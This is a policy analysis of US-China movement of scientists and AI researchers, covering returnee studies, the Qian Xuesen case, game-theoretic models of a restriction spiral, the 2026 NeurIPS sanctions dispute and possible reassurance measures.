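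Researchers who move are often both pushed out of one country and drawn to another. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes Duan Luming, a quantum physicist who left the University of Michigan for Tsinghua in 2018. He seems to have been mostly drawn to China, though the date could suggest that he was escaping the China Initiative. He had joined a Chinese talent program in 2001, helped set up a center at Tsinghua in 2010 and held a professorship there from 2011.

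A scientist might have had an offer from Tsinghua for years and accepted it only after the FBI questioned a colleague. She would have stayed if either the offer or the questioning had been absent, so it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of her decision to the investigation. Existing data allow only a rough estimate of how many people would have stayed if the investigations had been fairer.

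### Do these results apply to AI?

Only a small part of this evidence concerns AI. The 2022 draft counted 1,490 moves to China in 2021, of which 298 were in engineering and computer science. Unlike moves in science as a whole, these grew faster after 2018, at about 15% a year, up from 12%. Projecting the earlier trend as before gives 20 to 60 extra moves in 2021 across all of engineering and computing, and most of those people would not have been AI researchers.

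In the survey, engineers and computer scientists were more afraid of doing research than mathematicians and physicists were, and more inclined to avoid federal grants, but they were no more likely to consider leaving the country. Jobs in industry may explain this. An AI professor who is tired of disclosure forms can join a company in California, keep working on the same problems and earn far more, whereas a particle physicist has few such options. If many AI researchers move to industry, fear could do real damage to universities without driving many researchers out of the country. Li and his colleagues found that the scientists with Chinese collaborators who stopped publishing were disproportionately in engineering, computing and the physical sciences, but in their data someone who joins a secretive AI company would look the same as someone who gave up research.

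Findings about returnees also differ too much between fields to carry over to AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study of elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The strongest US-based Chinese scientists became more likely to return to China, but chemistry accounted for nearly all of the increase. After returning, chemists outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in America, while life scientists fell behind theirs.

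The findings on doctoral students are more likely to apply to AI. Graduates of top universities, whom AI programs particularly want, reacted most strongly. Students planning to work on machine learning also have more reason than most to expect visa trouble. But American AI companies offer them higher pay than almost any employer elsewhere. The effect on AI enrollment could be larger or smaller than 15%, and it may have changed since 2019.

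### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against driving scientists away almost always mention Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials accused him of having been a Communist and revoked his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they stopped him and kept him under partial house arrest for five years, because they also feared what he knew. They let him go in 1955 after negotiations with Beijing. As Lim notes, nobody ever substantiated the claim that he was a security threat. Qian returned to China and led its missile and space programs.

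The United States ordered Qian's deportation but then prevented him from leaving for five years, though writers usually just say that it deported him. During those years, it didn't use his skills or let anyone else use them. His case is an argument against suspecting people without good evidence, and against assuming that their knowledge will become useless if officials keep them in the country long enough.

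Qian's case shows that a mistake of this size is possible, but not how common such mistakes are. He is famous because he was exceptional, and hardly anyone remembers the scientists who left under suspicion and had ordinary careers. His case also doesn't show how much later China would have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and advisers too in the 1950s.

Supporters of strict security can point to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain and the United States trusted with atomic bomb research. In 1950 he confessed to passing secrets from that research to the Soviet Union. Generalizing from only one of these cases would mean trusting too many people if it were Qian's and too few if it were Fuchs's.

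## Does treating researchers as a security risk deepen suspicion between the United States and China?

In a few cases, measures against researchers have visibly made the other side more suspicious. There is much less evidence that American and Chinese measures have escalated in response to each other, because other causes adequately explain most of the large ones.

The spiral argument applies the security dilemma to researchers who move between laboratories. In such a spiral, one government's protective measure leads the other to do something it would not otherwise have done, which then prompts the first to go further. It is hard to show that the second government would not have acted anyway. Two governments that both consider AI vital might tighten their rules every year without reacting to each other, and the timeline would look much like a spiral.

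A 2020 dispute over journalists is a clear example of a spiral. In February the US State Department classed five Chinese state media organizations as foreign missions, and in early March it cut the number of Chinese citizens they could employ in America. Two weeks later China expelled reporters from three American newspapers, citing the American cuts as a reason. The two governments have rarely been so open about why they restrict AI researchers.

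### The argument as a game

Suppose each government can either stay open, letting researchers come and go, or restrict them. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

| | China stays open | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stays open** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States restricts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

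Let p be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing staying open. If Washington stays open, it gets 4 if Beijing is open and nothing if Beijing restricts, an average of 4p. If Washington restricts, it gets 3 if Beijing is open and 2 if Beijing restricts, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying open is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is more than two thirds. The same calculation holds for Beijing.

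Both governments prefer mutual openness, but either will impose restrictions if it sees a 40% chance that the other is about to do so. Suspicion alone can therefore end an arrangement that both prefer, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt. Openness is also hard to restore, because once both governments have imposed restrictions, the first to reopen sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0 unless the other follows.

Now suppose that restricting against an open partner is worth 5 instead of 3. Restricting is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from staying open for any probability p. Each government restricts even if it is certain that the other will stay open. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the governments play it only once, neither suspicion nor reassurance affects what they choose.

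The result also depends on the payoff of 0 for a government that stays open while the other restricts. If that payoff were 1 in the first version, openness would need only a better-than-even chance that the other government stays open to be the better choice. If it were 3, openness would be the best choice whatever the other did. Simon sees the United States roughly this way, since he thinks it benefits from Chinese researchers even when Beijing is uncooperative.

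In the first version, a couple of ambiguous measures can be enough to make a government restrict. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing wants to stay open, and Beijing then introduces exit checks for some engineers. There might be a 40% chance that a government that wants openness would do this, to protect a few real secrets, and an 80% chance that a government that plans to restrict would. By Bayes' rule, Washington's confidence should fall to two thirds (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 against 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), which is exactly the threshold. A second such measure lowers it to one half, and Washington restricts, even though Beijing may have wanted openness all along.

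### Which game fits AI researchers?

The answer is probably different for students and for senior engineers.

The United States gains little by excluding Chinese students while China lets them leave, because it avoids some leaks but loses people who would mostly have stayed. According to federal data cited by Simon, 83% of the Chinese students who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Unless leaks do far more harm than anyone has demonstrated, the United States does better when both countries are open than when it alone restricts students, so the first version fits students better.

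China has more to gain from restricting its senior AI engineers while America stays open. It can keep those engineers at home while still sending students to American universities and later recruiting some of those students back. For the senior engineers, China's payoff may well be 5, though it would be lower if exit controls deterred enough of the researchers Beijing hopes to bring home.

A government might restrict researchers because it has become suspicious enough of the other side, or because it sees an advantage in doing so whatever it believes about the other side. Since both motives lead to restrictions, the restrictions alone don't show which one is behind them. The government's reaction when the other side opens up would be more informative, because we would expect a fearful government to relax its restrictions, but not one seeking an advantage.

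Two recent cases provide weak evidence of how China responds when the United States eases its stance toward Chinese researchers and students. The United States closed the China Initiative in February 2022, but Reuters found in 2023 that China's Qiming program was still concealing its recruits. In August 2025 President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome, and by May 2026 China was reportedly making more AI staff ask permission to travel. In both cases, China seems to have taken advantage of the easing rather than been reassured by it. But Washington kept its ban on graduate students from military-linked universities throughout, so Beijing could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

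The game also leaves out many of the two governments' motives. The $100,000 visa fee was mainly about American jobs, and Washington might have introduced it even if China had no AI industry. Governments are not the only players either, as a dispute over an academic conference showed in March 2026.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On March 23 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published the handbook for its 2026 conference. The foundation said it could not provide "services," including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US government database listing dozens of Chinese entities. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) names Huawei and SenseTime among the companies the rule would have shut out.

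Two days later the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do other academic work for the conference. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, stopped funding scholars to attend. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's complaint that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges."

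NeurIPS backed down later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. It said the restriction applied only to those on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the United States often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The conference had applied that list before. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page places Huawei and SenseTime on the Treasury's list. That appears to be a mistake, because if they were on it, both companies would still have been barred after the reversal.

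The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not lift its measures after the apology, though they were milder than some accounts suggest. Under its *Statement* (2026), NeurIPS papers no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST-funded projects, but CAST still recognizes their academic influence if Chinese societies have evaluated them fairly.

The dispute supports the spiral argument because CAST treated a clerical error as an act of American power and kept its countermeasure after NeurIPS corrected the error. Chinese researchers then had to worry about their own authorities as well. A scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers, because people at home might consider it "politically incorrect" and their careers might suffer.

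But the American government had not adopted any new measure, and the protest succeeded in four days. CAST may also have wanted to strengthen Chinese conferences, since it redirected some of the money to them. In the following weeks, Chinese scientific bodies asked the organizers of domestic AI conferences how to make them more competitive. The dispute gave officials who already wanted stronger domestic conferences a good argument for them.

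A very similar dispute arose in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because of new US export restrictions. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE reversed the decision within days. Chinese engineers continued to publish with IEEE in large numbers, which suggests that such disputes need not do lasting damage.

No published count shows whether Chinese submissions to NeurIPS fell in 2026. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and its organizing committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. At another leading AI conference, held in Rio de Janeiro in April, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the top 50 institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). That share indicates how much exchange continues, but it doesn't measure the dispute's effect,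 because researchers submitted those papers the previous autumn.

### Other sequences of events

A measure looks more like part of a spiral if it came soon after the other side's step and the government gave that step as its reason. Few of the main measures meet both conditions:

| Earlier step | Later step | Reason given for the later step | Fit with a spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arrests of Thousand Talents participants | China hides the names of recruits, from 2018 | None in public | Good |
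| China's policy of military-civil fusion | Proclamation 10043, 2020 | To keep technology from China's military | Weak |
| Arrest of Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at US request, 2018 | China advises AI leaders to avoid America, 2025 | Fear of detention and leaks, according to press reports | Fair |
| Meta's agreement to buy Manus, December 2025 | China bars the founders from leaving, 2026 | Possible breach of investment rules | Weak |
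| US sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft, October 2026 | China promises countermeasures | The sanctions | Good, but no countermeasure yet known |

American arrests led China to hide the names of talent program recruits, and the secrecy then made American officials more suspicious of the programs. This is the only case in which every step of the argument is visible.

Proclamation 10043 is a poor example of one country's suspicion deepening the other's, because the United States issued it in response to military-civil fusion, a Chinese weapons policy that American officials could dislike without misreading it. China's 2025 travel advice is a somewhat better example, since China would have had less reason to fear detentions if Canada had never arrested Meng. But the advice came more than six years after the arrest and about six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so the sudden value of DeepSeek's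 engineers probably mattered more.

Observers may also mistake a temporary measure for a lasting policy. Three days after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) called the order a "new policy turn" in its subtitle. The department withdrew the order before the end of the month.

### How suspicion affects individuals

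American public opinion has made it easier for officials to take measures against Chinese researchers, but it does not explain when they act. The Pew Research Center found in early 2021 that 55% of Americans favored limits on Chinese students. In spring 2025, it found that 33% called China an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. Two months later, despite this decline, Secretary of State Rubio announced his plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

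Fan, Pan and colleagues (2020) report an experiment on Chinese students' attitudes in *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*. In spring 2020 they surveyed more than 300 Chinese first-year students at 62 American universities, and another 500 at three top universities in China. The students in America were less nationalistic and more liberal than those in China. Two of the researchers, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, note in a summary for the political science website Good Authority that part of that gap may reflect caution in China about answering political questions.

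The researchers then randomly divided the students in America into three groups. All read about Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom the authorities silenced for speaking out about covid-19 and who later died of it. One group read a Chinese article and ten comments from Chinese social media that criticized the government. Another read an American article and ten critical comments by Americans. The last group also read an American article, but with five comments criticizing the government and five racist comments blaming Chinese people for the virus.

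Students who had read the racist remarks were more likely than those who had read the Chinese comments to say that China's political system suits the country and does not need to change. Non-racist criticism from Americans had no such effect. The effect was largest among the least nationalistic students, whom the US government might have expected to be most sympathetic to it.

The students were randomly assigned what to read, so the experiment is good evidence that racist insults changed their answers. It is weaker evidence for the spiral argument. The students read strangers' remarks online, which is quite different from being refused a visa or questioned by the FBI, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Their opinion of the American political system did not get worse. They became more willing to defend China's system, but that does not mean that they, let alone officials in Beijing,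 became more afraid of the United States.

The finding about criticism may matter for how governments write their rules. If students tolerate harsh criticism of their government but resent insults to Chinese people, they may also accept rules based on a person's conduct more readily than rules based on national origin, though Fan and her colleagues did not test this.

Some AI researchers have said publicly that such rhetoric influenced them. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, wrote on his website that Anthropic's "anti-Chinese statements" made up about 40% of his reason for leaving. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who went from OpenAI to Tencent.) Anthropic had announced that month that it would stop serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. Yao added that most of his colleagues probably disagreed with the statements, and he gave few details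 about the other 60%. First-hand accounts of researchers acting on such grievances are rare. But Yao moved to another American company, so the United States did not lose him.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a September 2026 blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post, which circulated widely. Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own specialty within a year, but feels that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." His reasoning resembles the first version of the game, in that he works on something he fears because he assumes others will do it anyway. However, he is worried about a few companies controlling AI, and the translated passages don't mention visas or investigations.

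American companies have given Chinese readers other reasons for distrust. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. In May, Anthropic published a paper that favored keeping a 12- to 24-month American lead. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper linked to China's science ministry, describes the paper as advice to Washington on slowing down Chinese AI. The resentment was based on a fair reading of the paper.

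Students who feel the same tension can draw opposite conclusions about where to work. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that he could work at the frontier of AI in China too. Another, at the University of Florida, was researching sensors with military uses and wondering whether to seek permanent residence and join an American defense company.

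### Reasons for restriction other than suspicion

Some of the suspicion is justified, because theft happens. A company that monitors its engineers' downloads more closely after a case like Ding's is responding to a theft, and would have the same reason to do so even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

Beijing also launched its Thousand Talents recruitment program in 2008 because so many Chinese scientists were choosing to stay in America. American hostility had little to do with it. Washington did not shorten some students' visas or start the China Initiative until ten years later, so the program could not have been a reaction to either.

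Private hiring offers raise a similar difficulty for the spiral argument. Press reports attribute China's travel controls partly to a fear that Western companies will hire its engineers. If Washington dropped all its restrictions, American companies could make more of these offers, and Beijing might tighten its controls. The spiral argument predicts that Beijing would relax them. Both effects could operate at once, since American openness could reduce Beijing's fear of being shut out while increasing its fear of losing people.

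Chinese propaganda is another source of suspicion that does not depend on how Washington treats researchers. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analyzes more than 800,000 posts by Chinese state-affiliated media on the social media platform Weibo and finds that hostile coverage of foreign rivals was consistently common. No single visa rule can explain such persistent coverage. However, American measures give propagandists true stories to use, and readers may find those more convincing.

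Many researchers still move despite all this. About 63,000 Chinese students were studying mathematics or computer science at American universities in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Simon. If suspicion had been reinforcing itself unchecked since 2018, that number should be far lower.

Joint research has held up less well. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who studied 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that US-Chinese cooperation on AI peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, said people now worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said he could hardly find an applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. Fear probably explains some of this, but Chinese scientists also need American partners less than they used to, and applicants from the best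 Chinese universities have better options at home.

### What would lower suspicion?

A step reassures a rival only if a hostile government would be less likely to take it than a well-meaning one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington wants openness. A friendly speech should not change that estimate if Washington would give it either way. But if Washington takes a step that a well-meaning government would take with a probability of 60% and a hostile one with a probability of 20%, Beijing should raise its estimate to 75%, above the threshold of two thirds (0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75).

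Narrow, published criteria do well on this test. If the State Department published the list of universities it uses to apply Proclamation 10043, Beijing could check whether consular officers were using the proclamation against anyone else. Officials who wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general would dislike that limit, so accepting it would be some evidence of narrower aims. A very long list would suggest broader aims and do little to reassure Beijing. China could similarly publish the kinds of AI jobs that require permission to travel, along with a deadline for decisions. It might refuse because the list would show foreign recruiters which jobs it considers most valuable.

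In November 2021, the United States and China agreed to ease restrictions on each other's journalists after the expulsions of the previous year. They could take similar reciprocal visa steps for researchers. Washington could restore five-year visas for the Chinese graduate students whose visas it shortened in 2018, and Beijing could promise in writing that Chinese researchers who live abroad may visit home and leave again. The Chinese promise would be more informative, because Beijing would be giving up the kind of hold it has over the founders of Manus. The two sides might struggle to agree that the steps were equal, since the American step mainly helps students and the Chinese step mainly helps established researchers.

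Concessions made in trade talks are less reassuring. When Trump welcomed Chinese students after trade negotiations in June 2025, he showed Beijing that he was willing to bargain over their visas, but not whether his officials considered the students dangerous.

Agreeing to scientific exchanges probably reveals the least about a government's intentions, because even a government that plans to restrict researchers would want to know what the other side's laboratories are doing. In December 2024 the two countries renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The narrower scope reflected how little they trusted each other over AI. Exchanges can still correct factual mistakes. The NeurIPS dispute might never have happened if the foundation had shown its draft rule to a few Chinese researchers before publishing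 it.

In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen says he thinks open societies should treat "flight risk" as real when they decide whom to train or hire, but should not copy China's travel restrictions. Where the public pays for someone's training, he would consider cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later jobs. He rejects discrimination by ethnicity or nationality. Rules that applied to everyone would be less insulting than a ban on one country's citizens. Yet his proposal is a small example of the spiral argument, because he justifies it by pointing to Chinese controls, and Beijing could then cite his reporting requirements to justify its own.

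None of these steps would do much if a government gains most by restricting while the other stays open. The other government would have to reduce that gain. Washington could, for instance, admit fewer Chinese students for as long as Beijing prevents its AI engineers from traveling. That might lower China's payoff from 5 to below 4, but it would punish students for a policy they had no part in, and Beijing would almost certainly call it hostile.
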